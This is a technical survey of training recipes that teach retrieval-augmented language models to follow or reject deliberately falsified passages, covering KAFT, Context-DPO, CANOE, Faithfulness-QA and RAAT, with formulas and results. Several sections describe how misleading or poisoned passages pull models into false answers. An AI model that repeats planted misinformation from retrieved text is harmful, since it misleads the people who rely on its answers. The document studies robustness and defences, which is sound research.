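# Whether language models should follow or reject counterfactual retrieved passages in training labels

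## What is a counterfactual passage, and what does its training label decide?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component picks a few passages from a document collection, and a language model answers a question with those passages in its input. Assistants that search the web work this way, as do tools that answer questions about a company's own files. Developers often train such models further on worked examples of the task. In some of those examples, a researcher has deliberately edited the passage so that it states something false. Some training recipes label the passage's false answer as correct, while others label the true answer as correct.

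### Where the answer comes from

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name and the basic design. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One network, the retriever, turns the question and every chunk into vectors (lists of numbers), scores each chunk by the inner product of its vector with the question's, and returns the five or ten best. A second network, the generator, takes the question joined to a retrieved chunk and produces the answer piece by piece. For a question $x$, passages $z$ and an answer $y$, the model computes

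$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z),$$

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages, so a passage with a high retrieval score counts for more. Many later systems drop the sum and put all the passages into a single prompt, but the division of labour is the same.

The generator's weights also hold facts learned in earlier training on large amounts of text. Researchers measure this parametric knowledge, or the model's memory, "closed-book", by asking the question without a passage. In the comparison Lewis and colleagues reported, the best closed-book model got 36.6 percent of the test questions in Natural Questions (a set of real search-engine queries) exactly right, against 44.5 percent for the best RAG model. So for many questions, an answer can come from either the weights or the passage, and the formula gives neither priority.

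Whatever priority the model ends up with comes largely from training. To fine-tune a model, developers assemble pairs, each with an input $x_j$ and a target $y_j$, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss

$$\sum_j -\log p(y_j \mid x_j).$$

The loss falls as the model gives the targets more probability. It does not depend on whether the target or the passage in the input is true. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the target's probability lowers the total probability of all other answers. Over thousands of pairs, the model learns whatever pattern predicts the targets from the inputs.

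### Swapping Hungary for Russia

A training example in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the training target matters. The question is "In which country did Warsaw Pact officials meet to dissolve the alliance?" The passage reports that on 25 February 1991 ministers from the remaining member states declared the Pact disbanded at a meeting in Hungary. This is a gold passage, a retrieved passage that supports the true answer.

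Li and colleagues turned the original passage into a counterfactual one, which supports a false answer. First they prompted a language model to invent a wrong answer. The prompt opened with "Let's play a game of writing fake answers" and gave worked examples, such as Richard D. Fairbank in place of Jeff Bezos as head of Amazon. For the Warsaw Pact question, the model produced "Russia". Next they discarded any invented answer that was too long or overlapped heavily with the real one. Finally they replaced every occurrence of "Hungary" in the passage with "Russia" and left the rest unchanged, including the date and the ministers.

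The edited passage is still relevant because it contains an answer to the question. An irrelevant passage, such as one on Norman art, contains no answer that could conflict with the true one.

The question and the edited passage need a target answer to form a training pair. The target can be a follow label, which is the answer stated in the counterfactual passage (here Russia), or a reject label, which is the true answer (here Hungary). Li and colleagues used the follow label.

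Suppose that, before training, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to Hungary and 0.3 to Russia when given the edited passage. With the follow label, Russia, the loss is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$, and the training step raises the probability of Russia. With the reject label, Hungary, the loss is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$, and the step raises the probability of Hungary further. The question, passage and starting weights are the same in both cases, so only the label determines which answer becomes more likely.

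The follow label mostly does not teach the model a falsehood about 1991. Li and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models the training questions without passages and counted how often the reply matched the invented answer. For the largest model, with 540 billion parameters, the rate rose from 0.6 percent before fine-tuning to 0.7 percent after. In the worst case among the five models, it rose from 6.1 to 7.2 percent. The models had learned a way of treating passages, which carries over to unedited ones.

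### A test that became training data

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced the edit, before the disagreement about its label began, to test whether a model answers from the passage or from memorised information. In the paper's opening example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and every mention of Germany in the passage has been replaced with Taiwan. The model still answers "Germany", which no longer appears in the passage, so the answer must have come from the weights.

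Their method, entity substitution, maps an example $(q, a, c)$, with question $q$, answer $a$ and passage $c$, to a new example $(q, a', c')$. Software that recognises names selects the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. A substitute $a'$ then replaces $a$ both throughout the passage and as the correct answer, so $(q, a', c')$ already includes a follow label.

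How much the new passage differs from the original depends on the choice of substitute. In the main version, the researchers drew another entity of the same type from the same dataset. They could also choose an entity by popularity, or use another name for the same entity ("Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter"), which changes the wording but not the fact. The last version used an entity of the wrong type, producing, for instance, a passage in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven. The researchers graded samples by hand and judged 84 percent of the same-type substitutions fluent, compared with 98 percent of the original passages and 16 percent of the wrong-type substitutions.

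To score a model they took only the questions that it had answered correctly with the original passage. They then counted how often, given the edited passage, it returned the original answer ($p_o$) or the substitute ($p_s$), and computed a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

The ratio is 0 for a model that always copies from the passage and 1 for a model that always falls back on memory. The generative models tested did neither consistently. A model fine-tuned on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time and reverted to the original up to 20 percent of the time. A model fine-tuned on news articles reverted up to 75 percent of the time. Many of the other responses matched neither answer. One model, asked what "El Pollo Loco" means and given a passage edited to say "Chile", replied "the oiled bird". Larger models relied more on memory. For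 questions seen in training, or with answers seen in training, the ratio rose from under 15 percent for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent for one with 11 billion.

These numbers come from small 2021 readers given a single passage, and they have not held up as a general rule. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a 2024 survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues, reports that a 2022 follow-up by Chen and colleagues found that models relied mostly on the passages instead. Chen and colleagues attributed the difference to the use of several passages at once and to crude swaps, which can make a text less coherent. Later work with larger models had mixed results, and the survey concludes that no definitive rule exists for which source a model prefers. The lasting contribution of Longpre and colleagues is their method of swapping answers to create counterfactual passages.

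They were also the first in this report to train on substituted passages. For every retrieved passage in their training set that contained the answer, they added a copy with the answer replaced by a substitute, and used the substitute as the copy's target. This enlarged the set by a quarter. On held-out questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, the memorization ratio fell from 27.1 to 1.9 percent. Accuracy on unedited news questions, which the model had not trained on, rose from 21.4 to 25.8 percent. Training on false passages with follow labels therefore made the model better at reading true ones, at least on unfamiliar material.

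The same paper also offers some support for the opposite view. With the absurd substitutions, such as a place name in place of a number or a date, the model kept the original answer at least 83 percent of the time on familiar questions. Longpre and colleagues did not count this as a fault. They observed that rejecting such a passage may be reasonable, and that it might give some protection against people who plant misinformation in a document collection.

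Later work continued both uses of the swap. Li and colleagues kept the substitute as the target, while *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of swap to some of the retrieved passages and kept the true answer as the target. The split persists in current work with reinforcement learning, where the model earns a reward for a correct answer instead of imitating a target. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares methods including one that rewards answers grounded in counterfactual passages and another that encourages reliance on memory when the evidence is misleading.

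### Conflict with memory and conflict between passages

A knowledge conflict occurs when two sources of an answer disagree. In a context-memory conflict, as Xu and colleagues define it, the passage disagrees with the model's parametric knowledge. The Warsaw Pact example is a context-memory conflict if the passage naming Russia is the only passage and the model would have answered "Hungary" without it. In an inter-context conflict, two passages disagree. Adding an unedited passage that names Hungary would make the example an inter-context conflict, regardless of the model's parametric knowledge.

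The two kinds of conflict differ in where the model can find the true answer. When the only passage is false, the true answer is nowhere in the input, so the model must draw on its weights to match a reject label. When a second passage gives the true answer, the model has to choose between the passages. Hong and colleagues mainly studied this second situation. Both kinds can occur together, since a model may remember the answer that one of two conflicting passages gives.

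A counterfactual passage contradicts the facts, but it conflicts with a model's memory only if the model has learned those facts. If a model never learned where the Pact was dissolved, it has no stored answer that contradicts "Russia", so the edited passage creates no context-memory conflict. Xu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to select test questions that match the tested model's existing knowledge. Li and colleagues did this by evaluating only on questions that all five of their pretrained models could answer closed-book.

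### Faithful to the passage, accurate about the world

An answer has context faithfulness if it agrees with the supplied passage, whether or not the passage is true, and factual accuracy if it agrees with the world, whatever the passage states. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is accurate but unfaithful. Answers to the original and edited Warsaw Pact passages cover all four combinations of faithful or unfaithful and accurate or inaccurate.

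| Country named in the passage | Model's answer | Faithful to the passage? | Accurate about the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Hungary | Yes | Yes |
| Hungary | Russia | No | No |
| Russia | Russia | Yes | No |
| Russia | Hungary | No | Yes |

The two standards agree on every answer when the passage is the original. A training set made only of gold passages therefore rewards both and cannot show which one the model has learned. The two standards give different answers when the passage is edited, which made the edited passage a good test and also means its label has to follow one of them.

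The usual term, "hallucination", is misleading here. Longpre and colleagues describe their training as a cure for hallucination, but the answers it suppresses, such as "Germany" to a question about the First World War, are true. For a related reason, *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, distinguishes hallucination from low factual accuracy.

Which standard is right depends on the task. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, describe tasks that require reporting what a source states. A summary of a controversial article should carry the article's claim, and a tool that extracts symptoms from a clinical note should keep what the patient reported even where it conflicts with medical knowledge. For open questions about the world, however, a faithful answer can be wrong. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*,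 imagines a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is faithful to the passage but gives the wrong answer to someone asking who holds the office today. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, observe that a system with one fixed behaviour will fail some of its users, either by repeating misleading text or by disregarding a document that the user asked about.

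### A corrected record and a false claim

Suppose a company appoints a new finance director and updates its staff directory, but the model behind its employee assistant was trained on text naming the previous director. The retrieved passage is right, the model's memory is out of date, and the company wants the assistant to give the name in the directory. A main attraction of retrieval is that it can correct a model in this way without retraining. Lewis and colleagues demonstrated this with 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With a Wikipedia index from the matching year, their model correctly named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders and 68 percent of the 2018 leaders. With the index from the wrong year, the figures fell to 12 and 4 percent. For developers who want to update models this way, the passage that moves the Warsaw Pact meeting to Russia stands in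 for an update. The passage is false, but to the model it is indistinguishable from a true correction, and the follow label prepares the model to accept one.

A person might ask a web-search assistant whether antibiotics cure influenza, and the assistant might retrieve a page that says they do, contradicting what the model correctly learned in training. Repeating the page's claim would be faithful to the source but could be harmful. Developers who worry about this case treat the same Warsaw Pact passage as a substitute for misinformation, and they use the reject label to train the model to resist it.

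Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflict to two causes, outdated memory and polluted text, and say that existing remedies have contradictory goals because they do not distinguish between the two. The edited passage does not show which cause is present either. When a passage states a false answer to a question, should developers train a model to give that answer or the true one? What in the input, if anything, could show the model which to give?

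## How do training recipes teach a model to follow counterfactual passages?

The simplest way to use the follow label is to fine-tune on ordinary question-answering data mixed with edited passages, as Longpre and colleagues did. But if every training passage contains the target answer, a model can learn to copy from any passage it receives, including the irrelevant ones that search components sometimes return. Li and colleagues, who built the Warsaw Pact example, designed knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT) to also teach a model when to ignore a passage.

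### A priority order written as targets

KAFT aims for a fixed order: a relevant passage comes first, the model's memory second and an irrelevant passage last. A passage counts as relevant only if it logically entails an answer, so a passage on the right topic can still be irrelevant. Let $M$ be the original model, $M'$ the fine-tuned one, and $c+q$ the passage joined to the question. Let $r$ be 1 if the passage entails an answer $a$, and 0 otherwise. The goal is then

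$$M'(c+q) = a \ \text{ if } r=1, \qquad M'(c+q) = M(q) \ \text{ if } r=0.$$

The model never receives $r$ and must infer it from the text. The two conditions are represented by four types of training example, which are shown here for the Warsaw Pact question.

| Passage supplied | Type | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Original, naming Hungary | Relevant | Hungary (from context) |
| Edited, naming Russia | Counterfactual | Russia (from context) |
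| On some other matter | Irrelevant | The model's own closed-book answer (irrelevant context) |
| None | Empty | The model's own closed-book answer (empty context) |

The words in brackets are part of the target, so the fine-tuned model also outputs the source of each answer. These tags do not distinguish true passages from false ones, since Hungary and Russia have the same tag.

The answers in the lower half of the table must come from the original model, so Li and colleagues collected them first. They gave each pretrained model a few worked examples, then asked it every question without a passage. Some examples used questions the model could answer reliably. For most models, others paired a question the model usually got wrong with "I don't know" or a question mark, which encouraged it to abstain when it had no answer. When a model abstained, the target became "unsure". Each model needed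 its own training set because the models had learned different facts.

This procedure can produce a false target for an irrelevant passage. If a model answers "Poland" to the Warsaw Pact question from memory, KAFT trains it to give the same answer when the passage is about something else. The usual practice is to use the true answer as the target, but in this case neither the passage nor the model's memory contains it. Li and colleagues found that such examples teach a model to disregard passages in general. They also sampled mostly questions that the model answered correctly from memory, so false targets like "Poland" were fairly rare.

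Edited passages were rare too. By the sampling weights that Li and colleagues list, they made up about 5 percent of the training examples.

### What KAFT did to T5 and PaLM

The 2022 experiments used five Google models: T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters, and PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion. Later recipes still follow the design of these experiments.

Li and colleagues measured controllability and robustness. Controllability is the share of edited passages for which the model gives the passage's false answer. They tested it on questions that all the pretrained models could answer correctly, and counted a response as a success if it contained more than 80 percent of the words in the false answer. Robustness is the share of irrelevant passages from which the model avoids extracting an answer. The passages for this test came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which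 people had marked some questions as unanswerable from the text. A response passed if fewer than half its words appeared in the passage, so a wrong answer from memory counts as robust.

The main comparison was with standard fine-tuning, which includes no edited passages and uses the true answer as the target whether or not the passage is relevant. On PaLM 540B, KAFT had 24 times the controllability of standard fine-tuning. No rate can exceed 100 percent, so the standard model must have followed the edited passage about 4 percent of the time or less, and the ratio is large partly because that rate is so low. KAFT's robustness was six times that of standard fine-tuning and 1.6 times that of the pretrained model. Performance on ordinary passages stayed about the same. One example asks which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, with a passage edited to name the Rolling Stones.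 The KAFT version of the larger T5 model answered "The Rolling Stones (from context)", while the pretrained and standard versions answered "Pink Floyd".

Removing the edited passages from the training mixture sharply reduced controllability, and removing the irrelevant ones sharply reduced robustness, so each type of example taught mostly the behaviour it was meant to teach. Adding edited passages slightly reduced robustness. In the closed-book check described earlier, the match rate for PaLM 62B even fell from 1.4 to 1.3 percent.

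All these results come from single training runs, as Li and colleagues state in the version they published in 2023. They had reported in the first draft that larger models ignore contradicting passages more, but in the published version they more cautiously say that the problem persists and may worsen with scale.

### Training against the remembered answer

KAFT trains the model to imitate a given answer, and the true answer becomes less likely only as a side effect. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explicitly trains the model to suppress the true answer. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input, one preferred and one dispreferred.

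In one example from Bi and colleagues, the question is who heads the state where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the edited passages, Moore is an American and Željko Komšić is the president of the United States. The preferred response reasons from these two false statements to the answer Komšić. The dispreferred response, which they call "stubborn", reasons from the real facts to Charles III. Sentence templates generate both chains of reasoning, so no person has to write or rank the responses.

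For an input $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\bigr), \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ controls how far the trained model may move from the frozen copy. $s(y)$ is positive if training has made a response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. In the earlier Warsaw Pact example, the model starts with a probability of 0.3 on Russia and 0.6 on Hungary. Both values of $s$ begin at 0, so the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If training reverses the two probabilities and $\beta$ is 0.5, $s$ becomes $\ln 2$ for Russia and $-\ln 2$ for Hungary. The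 input to $\sigma$ is then $0.5(\ln 2 + \ln 2) = \ln 2$, half of which comes from making Hungary less likely. Since $\sigma(\ln 2) = 2/3$, the loss falls to about 0.41.

Bi and colleagues tested four open models on ConFiQA, their own set of questions with edited passages. The table shows the percentage of single-step questions on which each model gave the passage's false answer. The middle column shows results after ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone.

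| Model | As released | Ordinary fine-tuning | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

The headline gains range from 35 percent for Llama 2 to 280 percent for Qwen2. These are averages of relative improvements across three tasks, and the Qwen2 average is high in large part because the released model scored 10 percent on one of them.

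The starting rates depend on a strict scoring rule that fails any response mentioning the original answer, even if the model reports the passage's claim and then corrects it. In later measurements with a looser rule, which accepts any response containing the passage's answer, the released Llama 3 8B scored 69.7 percent on the same kind of question. This matches its score under the strict rule after Context-DPO training.

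Those measurements come from Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to imitate their own 10,000 examples, its exact-match score on ConFiQA rose from 49.2 to 65.1, close to the 66.3 reached with Context-DPO. KAFT had also worked by imitation. Bi and colleagues concluded from the middle column of the table that imitation fails to teach the general habit and that preference pairs are needed, but their flat results are probably due more to their particular set-up than to imitation.

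To check whether the training had damaged the models' memory, Bi and colleagues ran TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, with no passages. Scores changed by about two points at most, so the knowledge survived, but the test doesn't measure how the models use that knowledge when a misleading passage is present.

Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they had not extensively validated Context-DPO in typical retrieval settings. Si and colleagues tested it on 2,800 questions with ordinary retrieved passages, which are often noisy and may lack the answer. Context-DPO lowered Llama 3 8B's exact-match score from 31.1 to 29.9 percent and a Qwen2.5 model's from 32.6 to 31.0 percent. Si and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they used the code that Bi and colleagues released.

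### Rewarding the passage's answer

The rival method, CANOE, trains models with reinforcement learning instead of written responses. Si and colleagues started from about 30,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a triple, such as a work, the relation "country of origin" and a country. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question around each fact, and the last item of the triple was the answer.

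Of the resulting 10,000 examples, 5,000 use true facts: 2,000 state the answer plainly, 2,000 require two to four steps of reasoning, and 1,000 mix the passages of up to three examples in random order. The other 5,000 are divided the same way but use false facts, with a similar real entity replacing the true answer. Si and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false examples so that a model could not do well by learning the facts instead of reading the passages.

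For each question the model in training generates seven responses. Each contains some reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words, and each can earn three rewards of one point:

- The short answer exactly matches the target.
- The long answer, put in place of the passage, leads the model to the correct short answer.
- The response has the required layout.

The training step then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose two of seven responses to the edited Warsaw Pact passage name Russia in both answers and five name Hungary, all in the right layout. The two get 3 points each and the five get 1 each, for an average of about 1.6, so the model becomes more likely to answer Russia. If all seven had named Hungary, the rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the example. The method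 therefore works only if the model already follows the passage some of the time.

The second reward guards against copying fragments of the passage regardless of the task, which the model began to do when it was rewarded only for short answers. For example, it replied "Ballet" when asked for the type and definition of a dance. A GPT-4o judge gave that version's long answers 23.5 out of 100 for quality, compared with 79.7 for full CANOE.

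Across 11 tasks, which also include summarising and simplifying texts, CANOE raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 47.7 to 70.3. GPT-4o, which is no longer a frontier model, scored 58.8. Part of the rise comes from a change in style, because exact matching penalises wordy answers. On one set of questions with true passages, exact matches rose from 11.4 to 82.7 percent, while responses containing the right answer rose from 59.3 to 84.9 percent. With this looser measure for the short-answer tasks, the overall average rose from 57.4 to 73.6.

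The gains carried over to ordinary retrieved passages, where exact matches rose from 31.1 to 40.9 percent. When Si and colleagues removed the passages from a set of science questions, the trained models were about as accurate as the untrained ones.

### How much do the false passages add?

One CANOE experiment helps isolate the effect of the false passages. Si and colleagues replaced all 5,000 counterfactual examples with factual ones and trained again. On the short-answer tasks, the average exact-match score was 36.3 for the Llama model before this training, 62.6 after training on true passages only, and 67.7 after training on the full mixture. The false passages accounted for about 5 of the 31 points gained. Li and colleagues had similarly found that cleaner labels improved controllability even without edited passages.

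A recipe without any false passages also appears to teach models to follow counterfactual ones. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) puts a relevant passage directly before each response in the training data and computes the loss on the response alone. The comparison models learned the same responses without the passages. On NQ Conflict, a benchmark designed to expose failures to use the passage, training with the passages raised accuracy from 54.1 to 75.1 percent for Llama 2 7B and from 60.7 to 72.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

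That training made the models gradually forget some of what they had known, an effect that the closed-book checks on KAFT, Context-DPO and CANOE did not find. As a remedy, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* suggests keeping two models and using the grounded one only when a passage is available.

### Producing edited passages in bulk

The recipes also differ in how they make a passage false, which affects what a model learns from the follow label. Li and colleagues replaced one string with another. Bi and colleagues had a language model write a true description and then swapped the names, because a model asked to describe a false fact may ignore or contradict it. Si and colleagues had GPT-4o write the passage directly from the false fact.

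The largest of these collections goes back to plain string replacement. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, released 99,094 edited examples in April 2026. They began with 174,640 questions from two established datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and processed them in four stages:

1. Name-recognition software collected 76,953 people, places, organisations, dates and other entities from the SQuAD passages, sorted by type.
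2. The same software looked for an entity in each passage that matched the answer, either exactly or by overlap.
3. The program drew a random replacement of the same type and roughly similar length, and substituted it for every occurrence of the original. The replacement became the target.
4. Six filters removed faulty results.

The filters keep a question only if the replacement has at least two characters and appears in the new passage but not the old one, the passage changed and has at least 50 characters, and the original entity occurred no more than ten times. About 57 percent of the questions survived the whole process. Most of the others were lost at the second stage, because many answers are common nouns or descriptive phrases that the software does not recognise as names.

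None of the filters checks whether the passage still makes sense. One edited biography gives the actor David Soul's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois", and the same substitution renames a baseball team the Amritsar White Sox. Pronouns stay the same, so "he" may now refer to a woman. A model can tell that passages like these are damaged without knowing where Soul was born, and rewarding it for following them teaches it to ignore signs of error.

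No filter checks that the original answer has been removed from the edited passage, either. One of the three examples printed in the paper asks which island group uses the rufiyaa. The target is "Sri Lanka", but the printed extract from the edited passage still reads "the currency of the Maldives". Either the table contains a mistake or the example is defective, in which case its label is wrong even by the standard of faithfulness to the passage. Ju and colleagues audited 200 examples, and all of them passed, including on removal of the original entity. But the audit was automatic and covered only the SQuAD half of the data, and the rufiyaa question comes from TriviaQA.

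*Faithfulness-QA* trains no model. It lists this as a limitation and leaves both training and evaluation to future work, so it does not yet provide evidence that these examples make a model more faithful. According to the acknowledgements, an AI research agent carried out the whole project, from the idea to the draft, under human supervision and correction.

Researchers can edit passages more selectively when they need only a few examples. *COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) studies distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher", using between 16 and 256 training examples. Half of the examples are edited passages whose target is the edited passage's answer. This makes them follow labels, although the paper's main aim is more efficient training. GPT-4o-mini proposes a false answer of the same type as the original and rewrites the passage as little as possible,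 adjusting any wording that depends on the answer.

A score then decides whether to keep the result. For a question $Q$, edited passage $C'$ and false answer $A'$, it is

$$\text{CFD} = \frac{L(A' \mid Q, C') \,/\, L(A' \mid Q)}{\text{AA} + \delta},$$

where $L$ is the teacher's loss on the false answer, AA measures the word overlap between the teacher's actual answer and $A'$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Low scores are good. If the teacher's loss on "Russia" is 2.0 from the question alone and 0.2 with the passage, the top of the fraction is 0.1. When the teacher also answers "Russia", the score is about 0.1. When it answers "Hungary", AA is 0 and the score becomes very large. The filter thus discards passages that fail to persuade the teacher, which may include some of the sharpest conflicts with memory.

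Replacing half the true training passages with edited ones, while keeping the number of examples equal, raised the average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) on unedited passages from 66.4 to 69.3 for a T5 student and from 66.2 to 67.7 for a Qwen2.5 student. On passages with substituted answers, the T5 student rose from 66.7 to 69.6 and the Qwen2.5 student from 49.2 to 53.6. The comparison students trained only on the questions the teacher was least certain about, which Kehelella and Dutta found the hardest to learn from, so a better choice of true passages might have narrowed the gap.

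### The case for the follow label

The oldest argument concerns updates, as in the earlier staff directory example. Li and colleagues point out that retraining a large model for every changed fact costs too much, and that changing the weights can disturb unrelated knowledge. Even preparing a corrected training corpus is difficult, because a fact may appear in many forms or follow only from several sentences together. They propose keeping a list of corrections in plain language and supplying the relevant ones with each question. The model's answers could then change with the list, without retraining. They assume that whoever maintains the list gets the corrections right.

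Specialised documents provide another reason to train a model to follow the passage. Bi and colleagues mention closed-domain applications that require strict adherence to outside material, and Si and colleagues give the example of a legal summary, which must reflect the document without distortion. The same reasoning applies to a company's private files. A model may have no memory of a private fact, but it can still answer with what is usual elsewhere. For example, an assistant asked about a firm's unusual notice period might give the common one, and the follow label trains it to give the period in the passage instead.

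The third argument, which is the central idea of Ju and colleagues' dataset, is that only a contradiction between passage and memory can distinguish a model that reads the passage from one whose memory happens to agree with it. This is a sound reason to edit passages, but it does not by itself favour the follow label. A reject label on the same passage would separate the two behaviours equally well, and would reinforce answering from memory instead. The choice of label has to rest on the first two arguments, which concern what the passages are for.

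Both reasons assume that the passage is trustworthy, and the papers seldom examine that assumption. Li and colleagues come closest. They cite 2021 work by Pan and colleagues in which the passage may be untrustworthy and the model should ignore it, and they suggest extending their priority order to several sources of different quality, but their experiments include no such source. The limitations that Bi and colleagues list concern ordinary retrieval and the effect of model size. In their ethics statement, they describe the method as designed to keep models from producing misleading information, which fits poorly with training targets that are deliberately false. Si and colleagues list four limitations and Ju and colleagues list six, but none concerns a source that is wrong.

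## How do training recipes teach a model to reject counterfactual passages?

The first recipes for the reject label, from 2023 and 2024, mostly used a second passage to supply the true answer. More recent ones use reinforcement learning to train the model to rely more on what it remembers.

### A classifier for altered passages

Hong and colleagues trained a small reader model, the 220-million-parameter Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), to answer questions and, at the same time, mark which passages the researchers had altered. FiD's encoder turns each passage, with the question in front, into vectors. The decoder then reads the vectors of all the passages together and writes the answer. Hong and colleagues added a one-layer classifier that takes the vectors of a single passage and scores how likely it is that the passage is altered. Because the classifier and the decoder share the encoder, training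 the classifier also changes the vectors that the decoder receives. The researchers hoped those vectors would then indicate to the decoder which passages were altered.

The loss is the sum of three terms. Let $y$ be the true answer, $H$ the vectors of all $M$ passages, $t_m$ a label that is 1 if passage $m$ is altered and 0 otherwise, $d_m$ the classifier's score for that passage, and $A$ the set of altered passages. Then

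$$L = \underbrace{-\ln p(y \mid H)}_{\text{answer}} \; \underbrace{-\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\bigl[t_m \ln d_m + (1-t_m)\ln(1-d_m)\bigr]}_{\text{each passage}} \; \underbrace{-\,\ln \frac{\sum_{m \in A} e^{d_m}}{\sum_{m} e^{d_m}}}_{\text{altered against unaltered}}.$$

The answer term contains the reject label, since $y$ remains the true answer however many passages contradict it. The middle term trains the classifier on one passage at a time. The last term compares passages, which keeps the unaltered majority from dominating training. With one altered passage among five, the last term equals $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ if the classifier gives all five the same score. It falls to about 1.03 if the altered passage scores 0.9 and the others score 0.1.

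Hong and colleagues altered passages with the name swap that Longpre and colleagues had introduced. About half of the retrieved passages contained the answer. The researchers altered each of these with a probability of 30, 50 or 75 percent, which changed roughly 15, 25 or 35 percent of all passages. They trained a separate model for each level and tested it at that level, reasoning that developers could estimate the share of misleading pages by sampling the web. They also tested a 2022 version of GPT-3.5 without further training. The table shows the percentage of 1,830 Natural Questions items on which each model's answer exactly matched the true one.

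| Passages altered | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| FiD with the classifier | 63.2 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted to find altered passages first | 54.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-3.5, given the FiD classifier's verdicts | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |

The classifier recovered four to six points for FiD and barely hurt performance on unaltered passages, but it did not undo most of the damage from altered ones. GPT-3.5 answered 36.8 percent of the questions correctly without passages. At the highest level of alteration, retrieval lowered that score by more than 12 points, and even with the classifier's verdicts the model did not get back to 36.8 percent.

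Part of the drop at that level occurs because the procedure can alter every passage that contains the answer, rather than because the model relies too readily on false passages. When two passages contain the answer and each has a 75 percent chance of alteration, both are altered 56 percent of the time. The input then no longer contains the true answer, and FiD could answer only 14.7 percent of the questions from memory.

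At the 25 percent level, the classifier's precision (the share of passages marked as altered that were altered) was 95.8 percent, but its recall (the share of altered passages that it marked) was only 64.8 percent. GPT-3.5, prompted to do the same job, had 32.3 percent precision and 51.0 percent recall. Marking passages at random would have given 25 percent precision, since a quarter of them were altered. Hong and colleagues say GPT-3.5 failed to recover because the classifier's recall was weak and because GPT-3.5 tends to do what the prompt's text suggests.

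### The hardest input sets the update

A year later, Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, applied the reject label to a larger model, Llama 2 7B. Their method, RAAT, treats a false passage as one of several kinds of retrieval noise. For every training question they prepared four inputs:

- a gold passage alone
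- the gold passage and an unrelated passage
- the gold passage and a passage on the right topic that lacks the answer
- the gold passage and a counterfactual passage, made by swapping the answer in a gold passage for a wrong name.

The target is the true answer in all four cases. The program computes the loss on each input, then updates the model mainly on the one with the largest loss:

$$L_{\text{ada}} = L_{\max} + 0.1\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})^2.$$

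Suppose the losses on "Hungary" are 0.2 with the gold passage alone, 0.3 with the unrelated passage added, 0.6 with the on-topic one and 1.1 with the counterfactual one. Then $L_{\text{ada}}$ is $1.1 + 0.1 \times 0.81 \approx 1.18$, and the update mainly reduces the loss on the counterfactual input. The squared term penalises a model for handling one kind of noise much better than another. Another layer is trained to classify which of the four kinds of input it receives, and its loss is added to the total at half the weight of $L_{\text{ada}}$.

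Fang and colleagues compared RAAT with simpler training of the same model, using 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets. These are the exact-match percentages:

| Training | Gold passage alone | Gold and counterfactual passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 38.4 |
| Gold passages only | 74.0 | 65.4 |
| All four inputs, weighted equally | 80.2 | 79.2 |
| RAAT | 83.1 | 82.1 |

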